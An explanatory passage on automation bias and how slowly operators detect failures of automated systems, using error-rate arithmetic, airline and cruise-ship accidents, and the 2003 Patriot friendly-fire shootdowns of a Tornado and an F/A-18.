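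A clean record is also evidence about only one kind of error. The US Army credited Patriot with nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003. Even if all nine were successes, they show only how the system classifies missiles, and a system that labelled every object in the sky a missile could have achieved the same record. To estimate how often Patriot would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, an analyst needs to know how many friendly aircraft it tracked and how many of those it labelled correctly. If a battery had tracked 1,000 without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.3%, which still allows up to 30 misclassifications in a campaign of 10,000 flights. That bound holds only if conditions stay the same, so 1,000 aircraft tracked in peacetime with working identification equipment are weak evidence about the error rate in a crowded wartime sky.

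The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, and using it as a best estimate can do harm. An air-defence crew who took 28% as the actual failure rate after nine successes might hold back a system that would have saved them. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution may backfire when people base later decisions on the figures. They recommend a Bayesian calculation, which combines the record with prior knowledge, such as test results or the performance of similar equipment. Without such knowledge, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. After nine successes, two standard "neutral" assumptions give expected failure rates of about 9% and 5%.

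### How many errors pass before the first catch?

In an invented example, an intelligence cell receives 40 identifications a day from an AI system with a good record. Overnight, the system's error rate rises from 1% to 5%. The staff check one in ten identifications, chosen at random, and catch 80% of the errors in those they check.

The chance that a case leads to a caught error is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.004, or 1 in 250. The staff therefore catch their first error after an average of 250 cases, which takes just over six days. By then the system has made an average of 12.5 errors (5 per cent of 250), including the one they caught.

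The same steps give a general result. Call the error rate e, the share of cases checked s, and the catch rate d:

- Average cases up to the first catch = 1/(e × s × d)
- Average errors up to the first catch = e × 1/(e × s × d) = 1/(s × d)

The error rate does not affect how many errors it takes, on average, for the staff to catch one. The staff have an 8% chance of checking and recognising each error, so the average is 12.5 errors. If the error rate had stayed at 1%, those errors would have been spread over 31 days. With a sharper decline in reliability, the staff would catch their first error sooner because errors would be more frequent.

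| Share of cases checked | Errors caught by each check | Average errors up to the first catch | Average days, at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 12.5 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 40% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 50 | 80% | 62.5 | 31 |

These are averages, and the actual time varies widely by chance. If the staff check one case in ten and catch 80% of the errors in those cases, they have an even chance of catching an error within about four days, but one time in twenty it takes them nearly 19 days or longer.

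A catch rate of 80% may also be too high. In the life-support experiment, only 57% of the students with an aid rejected its wrong diagnosis. A 57% catch rate would raise the average from 12.5 errors to 17.5.

The formula also shows how a good record can make a later failure more harmful. If a unit responds to years of reliable service by checking one case in 50 instead of one in ten, five times as many errors will pass before the first catch. The operator may have little control over this, because commanders influence the share checked through staffing and the pace of work, and designers influence the catch rate through the evidence they show the operator.

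The calculation assumes that staff check cases chosen at random. If they check only the cases the system marks as doubtful, they will never catch the errors it makes with high confidence. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, a trade article, makes the same point about alerts, that mistakes among the events a system has cleared stay hidden unless someone samples those events too.

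### Why one caught error is not enough

Catching the first error does not necessarily end the detection delay, because the staff may not realise that anything has changed. At the old error rate of 1%, they would catch an error about once a month, so one caught on the sixth day after the decline could easily be the usual monthly error.

Staff are only about 2.2 times as likely to catch their first error on the 250th case at a 5% error rate as at 1%. If they had thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the system had deteriorated to 5%, this catch should raise their estimate to about 1 in 5. That might justify more checks, but few commanders would withdraw a useful system over it.

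Further catches add evidence of a decline only slowly. On average, the third catch comes after 750 cases, or nearly 19 days, by which time the system has made 37.5 errors. The staff would then be justified in putting the chance of a decline at about 56%, assuming they know the old error rate and keep a shared record of the errors they catch. If three shifts catch one error each and don't share what they found, each has seen only an isolated mistake.

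The first error may be enough to reveal a failure, without statistics, if the staff trace it to a faulty sensor or a bad software update. How quickly they recognise the decline then depends on whether anyone asks why the error happened or just corrects it.

### When the truth comes late or never

All of this assumes that checkers can find out what was really there. In war, they often can't, and their chances depend on the kind of error. When the crew of the Gettysburg shot down an aircraft, the mistake could be discovered because the aviators survived and their own side knew what the aircraft was. If an army destroys a building because software wrongly identified it as a weapons store, its soldiers may never visit the ruins, and the strike may have destroyed the evidence. Boarding the Chinese ship in 2026 would at least have allowed American forces to inspect the cargo, whereas sinking it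 might have left the false report uncorrected.

If the staff in the example can establish the truth in only half the cases they check, the average number of errors up to the first catch doubles to 25. If instead every check produces a result but takes 30 days, the system, which makes two errors a day, makes another 60 while the staff wait for the result that exposes the first one. The average total is then about 72. This total depends on the error rate, because a system that errs more often makes more errors during the wait.

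The rule of three is also less reliable when ground truth is missing, because it assumes that someone has scored every case correctly. If a unit has used a system 300 times and knows of no errors, it may believe that the system's error rate is below 1%. But if the unit checked only one case in ten and would catch 80% of the errors in those cases, the same record is compatible with an error rate of about 12%.

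When targets are rare, a decline in detection can stay hidden even if records are complete. Suppose one radar track in 1,000 is a hostile surveillance drone, and a system's miss rate for these drones rises from 1% to 20%. If the system labels all the harmless tracks correctly, its overall accuracy falls only from 99.999% to 99.98%, a change that a commander watching that figure would barely see. At 40 tracks a day, a hostile drone appears every 25 days on average, and the system misses one about every four months. The crew will usually learn of a missed missile when it explodes, but they may not learn of a missed surveillance drone. If they rely on random checks of one track in ten, and those checks again catch 80% of the errors they cover, they will take more than four years on average to catch the first miss.

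## What do accidents in aviation and at sea show about slow recognition of failure?

Flight recorders and ships' logs can provide a full record of what happened, which military units often lack. Investigators can use them to work out when a machine went wrong, what its displays showed and when the people in charge noticed. Four accidents between 1972 and 2009 left records good enough to estimate the detection delay. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported on three of them and the Dutch Safety Board on the fourth.

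### Eastern 401: an unnoticed descent

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light confirming that the nose wheel was down failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot while they dealt with the light. The sequence in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973) runs as follows:

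- 11:37:24 p.m.: The aircraft dips by 100 feet. One of the pilots has probably nudged the control column, which switches off the function that holds the altitude.
- About 11:39:30: A pilot reduces power, probably to correct the airspeed, and the aircraft starts to descend.
- 11:40:38: A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody comments.
- 11:41:40: A controller, whose radar has just shown the aircraft at 900 feet, asks how things are going. The crew ask to turn back towards the airport.
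- 11:42:05: The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude."
- 11:42:12: The aircraft hits the Everglades.

Of the 176 people aboard, 101 died. The green light had failed because both its bulbs had burned out.

The crew took 4 minutes and 41 seconds to notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude, and they noticed only seven seconds before the crash. Nobody had the job of watching the instruments during that time. The captain and first officer spent most of it trying to refit the light's jammed lens, while the flight engineer was below the cockpit floor trying to see the wheel.

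When altitude hold disengaged, one light went off and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels, but no warning came on. The pilots also did not know how little pressure on the controls would change the aircraft's path in the mode that remained. They had little chance to learn this because Eastern's rules barred them from using that mode in service. About 30 seconds after the first dip, the crew corrected the 100-foot loss, apparently without asking why the autopilot had allowed it.

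The controller made the opposite error. He knew that his display sometimes showed a wrong altitude for up to three sweeps of the radar, so he thought a correct reading of 900 feet was probably a glitch. The crew's calm reply reassured him.

### China Airlines 006: an autopilot that hid the problem

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people aboard was at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours out of Taipei, when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. Uneven thrust makes an aircraft turn and roll towards the dead engine. A pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder. The 747's autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, and it used them until it ran out of travel. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives these times:

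- 10:11:10 a.m.: Three engines speed up and the fourth does not. The flight engineer notices and tries to revive it.
- 10:12:42: The engine flames out, and the aircraft begins to slow.
- 10:13:43: The autopilot has turned the control wheel about 23 degrees to the left, which is as far as it can go.
- 10:13:58: The aircraft passes through wings-level and starts to bank to the right.
- 10:14:50: The captain disconnects the autopilot, intending only to lower the nose faster. The bank has reached 64 degrees.

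The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet, losing parts of its tail, before the captain regained control. He landed in San Francisco with two people seriously injured.

This crew noticed the engine problem almost at once but missed the growing imbalance, which the autopilot masked for nearly three minutes by keeping the wings almost level. The only clear sign of the imbalance was the control wheel turning slowly by itself, and pilots do not normally include the wheel in their instrument scan. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the increasing effort. After that, the evidence was plain for 52 seconds on the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, but the captain was watching the airspeed indicator right beside it.

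When the captain did look at his attitude indicator, he saw the horizon line swing to vertical and thought the instrument had failed. The first officer's indicator and the standby showed the same thing, and all three were right. The NTSB concluded that both pilots had become disoriented in cloud. Within about a minute, they had gone from relying too much on the autopilot to disbelieving correct instruments.

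### Royal Majesty: 33 hours on a false position

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 12:52 p.m. its GPS receiver lost valid satellite data, which it regained only once during the voyage, for under three minutes shortly after 1 p.m. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed and can miss the effect of wind and current. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the warning was one second of chirps like those of a wristwatch, followed by "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches by three and a half. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

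The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if they were more than 200 metres apart. But once the GPS receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, the autopilot was comparing two similar calculations that drifted off together. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but in a form that the autopilot's software did not recognise.

By the evening of 10 June the ship was far to the west of its track, and contrary evidence began to arrive:

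- 6:45 p.m.: The chief officer finds a radar target where he expects the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the sunset stops him confirming it by eye, but he tells the master that the ship has passed the buoy.
- About 8:30: Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights. Nantucket has radio towers with red lights, which ships in the correct lane cannot usually see.
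- 8:42: A fishing boat radios a cruise ship, meaning to tell it that large cruise ships do not usually go there.
- 9:45 and again after 10:00: The second officer tells the master that he has seen the next buoy. He has not.
- Shortly after 10:10: A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead.
- 10:25: The ship runs aground 17 miles from where its officers think it is.

The master did not have the GPS position checked against Loran-C, a separate radio-navigation system already on the bridge, until after the ship ran aground. The delay was about 33 and a half hours. Nobody was hurt, and the grounding cost about $7 million.

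The letters "DR" had been on the screen almost the whole time. Every watch officer knew what they meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. A logging device at the back of the bridge was also recording courses of 197 and 000 degrees while the ship steered about 336. The crew normally set the shallow-water alarm to 3 metres at sea, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

The crew's experience may have made things worse. They had often seen the GPS drop out for a few minutes, and those dropouts usually triggered the autopilot's loud alarm, so they had good reason to think a GPS failure would set off the alarm too.

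The second officer's explanation is the clearest evidence of automation bias in these four accidents. He believed the GPS even though the missing buoy contradicted it. He said he had reported the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked it up.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: one wrong altimeter

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when the altimeter that measures height by radio on the captain's side read −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from that altimeter. It therefore went into the mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown and cut thrust to idle. The autopilot was using the correct altimeter on the other side, and it kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path as the speed fell. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800,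 near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) relates what followed to the aircraft's height:

- Joining the glide path: The pilots' displays show the word "RETARD", the name of the landing mode.
- 750 feet: The speed falls below the 144 knots the crew have selected. At 126 knots the frame of the airspeed indicator changes colour and flashes.
- 460 feet: The control column shakes to warn of an approaching stall, and the crew react.
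- 350 feet: The throttles are fully forward at last, nine seconds after the warning, but the wings have already stalled.

Nine of the 135 people aboard died. The low speed went unnoticed for roughly 25 seconds, based on the time an aircraft at that speed takes to descend from 750 to 460 feet on a standard three-degree glide path. The mode had been wrong for longer. The crew were still working through the landing checklist during the final descent, although their airline required them to finish it by 1,000 feet in such weather or abandon the approach.

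The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the pilots could not have known the autothrottle was using the bad reading, because neither their manuals nor their training explained the connection. In 2004 Boeing had added a warning against using the autothrottle for landing with a faulty radio altimeter, but only to a guide that crews consult before departure.

The automation also slowed the pilots' response. The first officer pushed the throttles forward as soon as the control column shook. The captain then took over, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the throttles back to idle. In an account for the Flight Safety Foundation, Lacagnina (2010) calls the pilots' reactions uncoordinated and incorrect.

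### What the delays measure

| Accident | What went unrecognised | What ended the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish 1951 | Speed below target | Stall warning | About 25 seconds |
| China Airlines 006 | Imbalance from the engine failure | Loss of control | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Eastern 401 | Loss of altitude hold | The first officer, 7 seconds before impact | 4 minutes 41 seconds |
| Royal Majesty | Loss of satellite position | Grounding | About 33.5 hours |

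The delay on the Royal Majesty was about 430 times as long as the one on Eastern 401 because the ship had open ocean to drift in, not because her officers were that much less attentive. In all four cases the delay ended with the accident or within seconds of disaster, so the figures are minimums that reflect how long the surroundings let the failure continue. When a target is wrongly identified, there may be no such event to end the delay.

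The four accidents had overlapping causes. Nobody registered the half-second chime on Eastern 401 or the one-second chirps on the Royal Majesty. In other cases there was no alarm. On Turkish 1951, for example, the 737's system accepted an altimeter reading of −8 feet as valid. Automation compensated for the fault on China Airlines 006, and to some extent on Turkish 1951, where the autopilot held the glide path while the aircraft lost speed. Confusion about the active mode contributed to the Eastern 401, Turkish 1951 and Royal Majesty accidents. Distraction affected the crews of the three aircraft but, as far as the testimony shows, not the crew of the ship.

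In the laboratory, complacency appeared when other tasks competed for attention, and the three aircraft accidents fit that finding. The Royal Majesty is different because its officers had a quiet watch and time to compare two instruments a short walk apart. It is the best example here of operators losing the habit of checking a system after it has worked well for a long time. The ship had relied on GPS for three years, and the second officer testified that he did not use Loran-C to verify it.

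No single remedy would have prevented all four accidents. A louder alarm might have prevented the Eastern 401 crash and the Royal Majesty grounding. The crew of China Airlines 006 already knew that an engine had failed, so an alarm for it would have given them no new information. They needed to see how much the autopilot was correcting for the failure.

### Air France 447: a failure that announced itself

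Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, shows that detecting a failure quickly is not enough. Kahn and colleagues recount that ice on parts of the aircraft made its speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot shut off. The crew knew immediately that they had to fly by hand, but they then put the aircraft into a stall and failed to recognise it, even with a stall warning sounding.

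Kahn and colleagues blame both the crew and the design, which produced so many alerts at once that the pilots could hardly tell what was happening. They also report a concern that pilots whom automation normally protects lose the skill to cope without it. The China Airlines captain's autopilot had kept flying until the aircraft was almost beyond recovery, and he took control without knowing how far it had rolled. In both cases, the person taking over had to work out the state of the aircraft while flying it.

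### Airbus, Boeing and the last word

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority. Airbus sets "hard" limits, so pilots can manoeuvre freely within them, but the computers block commands that would overstress the aircraft or make it lose control. Boeing sets "soft" limits, which pilots can override despite warnings and resistance. Hard limits therefore protect better against pilots' mistakes but worse against the computer's.

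Neither Airbus's nor Boeing's approach has eliminated accidents. An Airbus should be very hard to stall, but the protection depends on valid speed readings, which Air France 447 had lost. Boeing departed from its own philosophy with MCAS, software it added to the 737 Max to help prevent stalls. It did not explain the software well to pilots. Two 737 Max crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The NTSB later found that the pilots had not responded to the software's unintended activation as Boeing had assumed they would.

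Kahn and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not by itself prevent accidents. This is well supported, since every aircraft described above had at least two pilots at the controls. They also conclude that either philosophy can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it clearly. This is plausible but based on a handful of crashes, and they do not compare accident rates between the two makers or between consistent and inconsistent designs. The Turkish accident also doesn't fit neatly into the contrast between the two philosophies. The pilot of a Boeing nominally has final authority, but the autothrottle moved the levers back until someone disconnected it.

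### Can accidents prove bias?

The NTSB discusses over-reliance on automation in all three investigations and names it in its findings on cause in two. Accident reports cannot show how often over-reliance leads to an accident, because they leave out flights without accidents.

Suppose that 1,000 crews lose an engine in cruise. Of the 900 that leave the autopilot on, nine lose control, and of the 100 that disconnect it, one does. Nine of the ten accident reports will describe a crew that relied on the autopilot, even though 1% of crews lost control whether they left it on or not.

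The China Airlines case provides a small part of the missing comparison. The same engine on the same aircraft had lost power at high altitude on 15 and 18 February, and both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight. The NTSB took this as proof that the accident crew had enough time. But the logbook entries, which came to light only because a third flight went wrong, do not record whether the earlier crews left the autopilot on. If they did, reliance on it cannot explain why the accident flight turned out differently.

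Hindsight can also make a failure seem easier to recognize than it was. The NTSB wrote in 1973 that the instruments and the chime "should have alerted the crew", but that is easier to conclude with the recorder traces laid out in order. Each clue on the Royal Majesty had an innocent explanation when it arrived. Good investigators try to correct for hindsight, as the NTSB did when it acknowledged that the 747's heading had changed by only about four degrees in nearly three minutes, so slowly that the captain was unlikely to notice.

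Testimony can also be unreliable. The Royal Majesty's chief officer said he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship being 17 miles off its track a few hours later.

Accidents are much better evidence of how delays happen than of how often they happen. Physics and recorded data show that the 747's autopilot concealed the imbalance, and that would be true even if every other crew had coped. Simulator experiments with pilots come closer to measuring frequency, because researchers can give every crew the same fault.

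Incident reports fill part of the gap because they include cases that ended safely. In the NASA reports described earlier, distraction ranked above over-reliance. Gawron also reproduces an analysis of 14 accidents investigated around 1990 in which poor awareness of the situation was a factor. In 12 of them, someone failed to perceive information correctly or never had it. A failed automatic system contributed to that in only two, and over-reliance on a default assumption appears in one, a collision on a foggy runway. People missed important information in many accidents that had little to do with automation.

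These counts probably understate over-reliance, because the categories are hard to separate. Gawron gives Eastern 401 as an example of distraction, but it also involved over-reliance, since three people could turn their attention to a light bulb only because they believed the autopilot was flying the aircraft. Incident reports also depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to report it. If the altitude hold dropped out and the aircraft drifted back to the right height by luck, a crew that hadn't noticed would have nothing to report.

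## What happened when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two brought down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the friendly-fire rate as 18% of engagements.

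The evidence is thinner than for the airliners and the Royal Majesty. The Army boards that investigated the losses wrote classified reports. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11, Riggs (2004) found that the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown had data recorders, but none of them worked. Riggs had been embedded with that battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relies on unnamed sources for his account of it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

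### From radar contact to launch

Two soldiers run a Patriot engagement from a truck-mounted cabin, where they sit side by side at radar displays. A battalion command centre oversees several batteries, and an officer there, the tactical director, can give them orders. An engagement goes through these steps:

1. Detection: The radar picks up an object, and the computer starts a track, a continuously updated record of its position and movement.
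2. Classification: The computer compares the track with programmed criteria, such as the flight profile, and displays a symbol for the type of object. It may be an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals.
3. Identification: The battery sends an IFF challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with the right code. The operators add what they know from other units and apply the rules of engagement.
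4. Decision: An operator authorises the launch in semi-automatic mode, or can stop it in automatic mode.
5. Flight: An operator can still abort the missile on its way to the target.

Classification and identification overlap because the lack of an IFF reply is one of the criteria for classifying a track as a hostile missile. A broken transponder therefore removes the proof that an aircraft is friendly and makes it look more like a missile.

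When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed with ballistic missiles because, as Hawley explains, engaging them is too complex and too fast for a person to take part directly. Operators first used automatic mode in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

In 2003 the batteries' job was again to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly if a battery mistook it for a missile.

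### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American and British witnesses.

On the night of 22 March, two Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. At 2:48 a.m. Kuwaiti time, their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

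The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British board. A 2004 Times story, excerpted in AI Incident Database's *US Air Force's Patriot Missile Mistakenly Launched at Ally Fighter Jet*, also gave 60 seconds but may have taken the figure from the board. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Its findings, as reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), include no decision time. One minute is the best available figure, since the British and American investigators shared information, but it rests on the British inquiry alone.

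Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, as the board thought Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But if the Tornado had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, and the board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF code, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because of the poor link to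 headquarters.

The Tornado's crew were also unaware of a failure in their own equipment. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the Mode 4 system before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF challenge during the mission, so the fault may have lasted for most of the flight. Checking the switches could not have revealed it. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it.

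The Ministry of Defence's summary does not state whether the battery was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. It says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone authorised the shot. If so, the launch was a commission error only if the operators had evidence against the classification. In automatic mode, they would have had the same minute to stop a launch.

### The "second look"

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so that a person would take another look before firing. The computers could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking missiles, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This arrangement was still in force when Patriot shot down the F/A-18 ten days later.

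Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and were near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened on the ground, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion command centre, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position and the unit it was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

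The soldiers had other reasons to believe the symbol represented a missile. Riggs reports that it did not resemble the false missile tracks they had seen before. The computer showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the second battery, and intelligence officers had predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads in the area. The command centre's display showed another object nearby, which the radar marked as unknown.

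According to Hawley, the tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. He either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired, killing the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The engagement briefly looked like a success because the soldiers' displays showed that Patriot had destroyed a ballistic missile. Riggs describes the crews as euphoric. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. An operator who sees the expected target disappear has no reason to suspect a misclassification, so the display delayed recognition of the error even after the shot.

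Other accounts of the launch differ from Hawley's. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. This is compatible with Hawley's version if Central Command meant an order to ready the launchers that resulted in a launch, and Riggs's sources also describe such an order leading to an automated launch. A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, is harder to reconcile with Hawley's version. As quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, it found that the operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Hawley's version is more detailed, and his team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the case. But only the classified evidence could show whether someone approved a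 launch or triggered one by accident.

If Hawley is right, the second look failed because returning a launcher to ready prepared it to fire and, in automatic mode, also gave it permission to fire. The tactical director thought he could still decide whether to fire after that step. The pilots of Eastern 401 and Turkish 1951 had likewise misunderstood which mode their automation was in.

The standby arrangement also added a pause, but during it the soldiers still saw the same symbol on the same displays and had only seconds before the predicted impact. A second look is more likely to catch an error if it uses a source the first did not, such as a different sensor or a call to the controllers who know where friendly aircraft are.

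### Did the batteries confirm each other's mistake?

Before the F/A-18 was shot down, two Patriot batteries and a command centre all agreed that a missile was coming. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the observers' errors are independent. Suppose each battery mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same aircraft only once in a million cases, but if a single cause misleads both, this can happen nearly once in 1,000. The two batteries used the same kind of radar and software and shared their tracks, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

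Accounts differ on what misled them. Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which matches Central Command's account. In 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference with the radar had created a false track. On this account, Patriot fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find and strike a target in the last part of its flight, and the seeker found the F/A-18.

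This difference affects what the operators could have noticed. Riggs reports that a crew member could press a tab to see whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. If Patriot had mislabelled the jet's own track, the speed would probably have exposed the mistake. But if interference had created a separate track, its recorded speed might have looked right for a missile, and checking it might have made the soldiers even more confident.

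A third battery avoided the same error. About 100 miles to the south, according to Riggs's sources, the symbol for the other F/A-18 changed from unknown to ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. This suggests that a crew with enough time could use the data to detect at least some misclassifications.

The comparison is informative but imperfect. The southern battery had more time because it was further to the rear, and no missile appeared to be heading for it. Its officers may also have been more sceptical or better trained. Riggs's sources are also not always reliable. They told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, whereas Hawley and the British board both say it was classified as an anti-radiation missile.

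### How much was automation bias?

Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias among the operators, whom the Army had taught to trust the system without question. But he warns against blaming them too much, because designers, trainers and commanders had made the decisions that led to that trust years before. The British board lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and only one, firing doctrine and crew training, deals directly with trust in the system. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

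| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Aircraft's IFF silent; battery without Mode 1 codes | Role of IFF unclear from the public accounts |
| Classification | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad for Iraq | Misclassified aircraft, or a false track from radar interference |
| Communications | Battery largely cut off from the wider air picture | Batteries and command centre reinforced each other's error |
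| Rules and procedures | Firing in self-defence permitted | Order to ready launchers caused an automatic launch |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Seconds |
| Reliance on the system | Crew trained to trust it and fire early | Flight data unchecked before launch |

According to the board, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement of the Tornado. Narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, might have prevented them too. Since removing any one of several causes could have saved the aircraft, it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the blame.

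The case for automation bias in the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is fairly weak, because they looked for other evidence by sending an IFF challenge. The lack of a reply supported the computer's classification. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that Mode 4 was the battery's only source of identification once it had lost its data link and Mode 1 codes. When Mode 4 failed, the crew had no way to correct the computer's classification.

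The crew could still have given less weight to the lack of a reply. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Even if it failed on only 1% of the 41,000 coalition flights in the 30-day campaign, 410 friendly flights would have failed to reply, compared with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. A crew who knew this would have had good reason to doubt that an aircraft was hostile just because it didn't reply. It is unclear whether this crew knew it, and the British board found that their training had not focused on false alarms.

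The F/A-18 shootdown is a better example of automation bias because the operators could have called up flight data that they did not use. But they had only seconds to do so, and in Hawley's account the tactical director did not intend to fire. He trusted a false track, as the others did, but the missile launched because he was mistaken about the mode. The Center for Naval Analyses' version, in which an operator approved the launch without scrutiny, would be a much clearer case of bias.

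The Tornado battery had little contact with other units, and the British board thought that better communication links would have helped it. The F/A-18 batteries did have links, but used them to pass on a false identification. The Defense Science Board wanted air defence systems to share and match their tracks better. That would help if the shared data included independent evidence, such as an aircraft's flight plan or data from another type of radar. Passing on one battery's classification as though it were confirmed could make other operators more likely to believe an error.

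The way the Army used automatic operation also made rare errors costly. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, and operators trained to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks and were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The campaign's totals show why. Let F be the number of friendly flights, e the chance that a flight ends in a mistaken engagement, and M the number of enemy missiles engaged. The share of engagements that are against friends is then:

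F × e / (F × e + M)

Two losses in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,500. Because there were only nine enemy missiles, those two errors still made up 2 of the 11 engagements. For friendly fire to make up only 1% of engagements, Patriot and its crews would have needed to make fewer than one error in about 450,000 flights. With 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of engagements.

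The number of flights only roughly measures how many chances there were for error. Many aircraft never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board thought batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The calculation also leaves out false classifications that crews caught in time.

### Should the tactical director have stopped the missile?

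An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not terminating the engagement. The board determined that there had been enough evidence after the launch to terminate it. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

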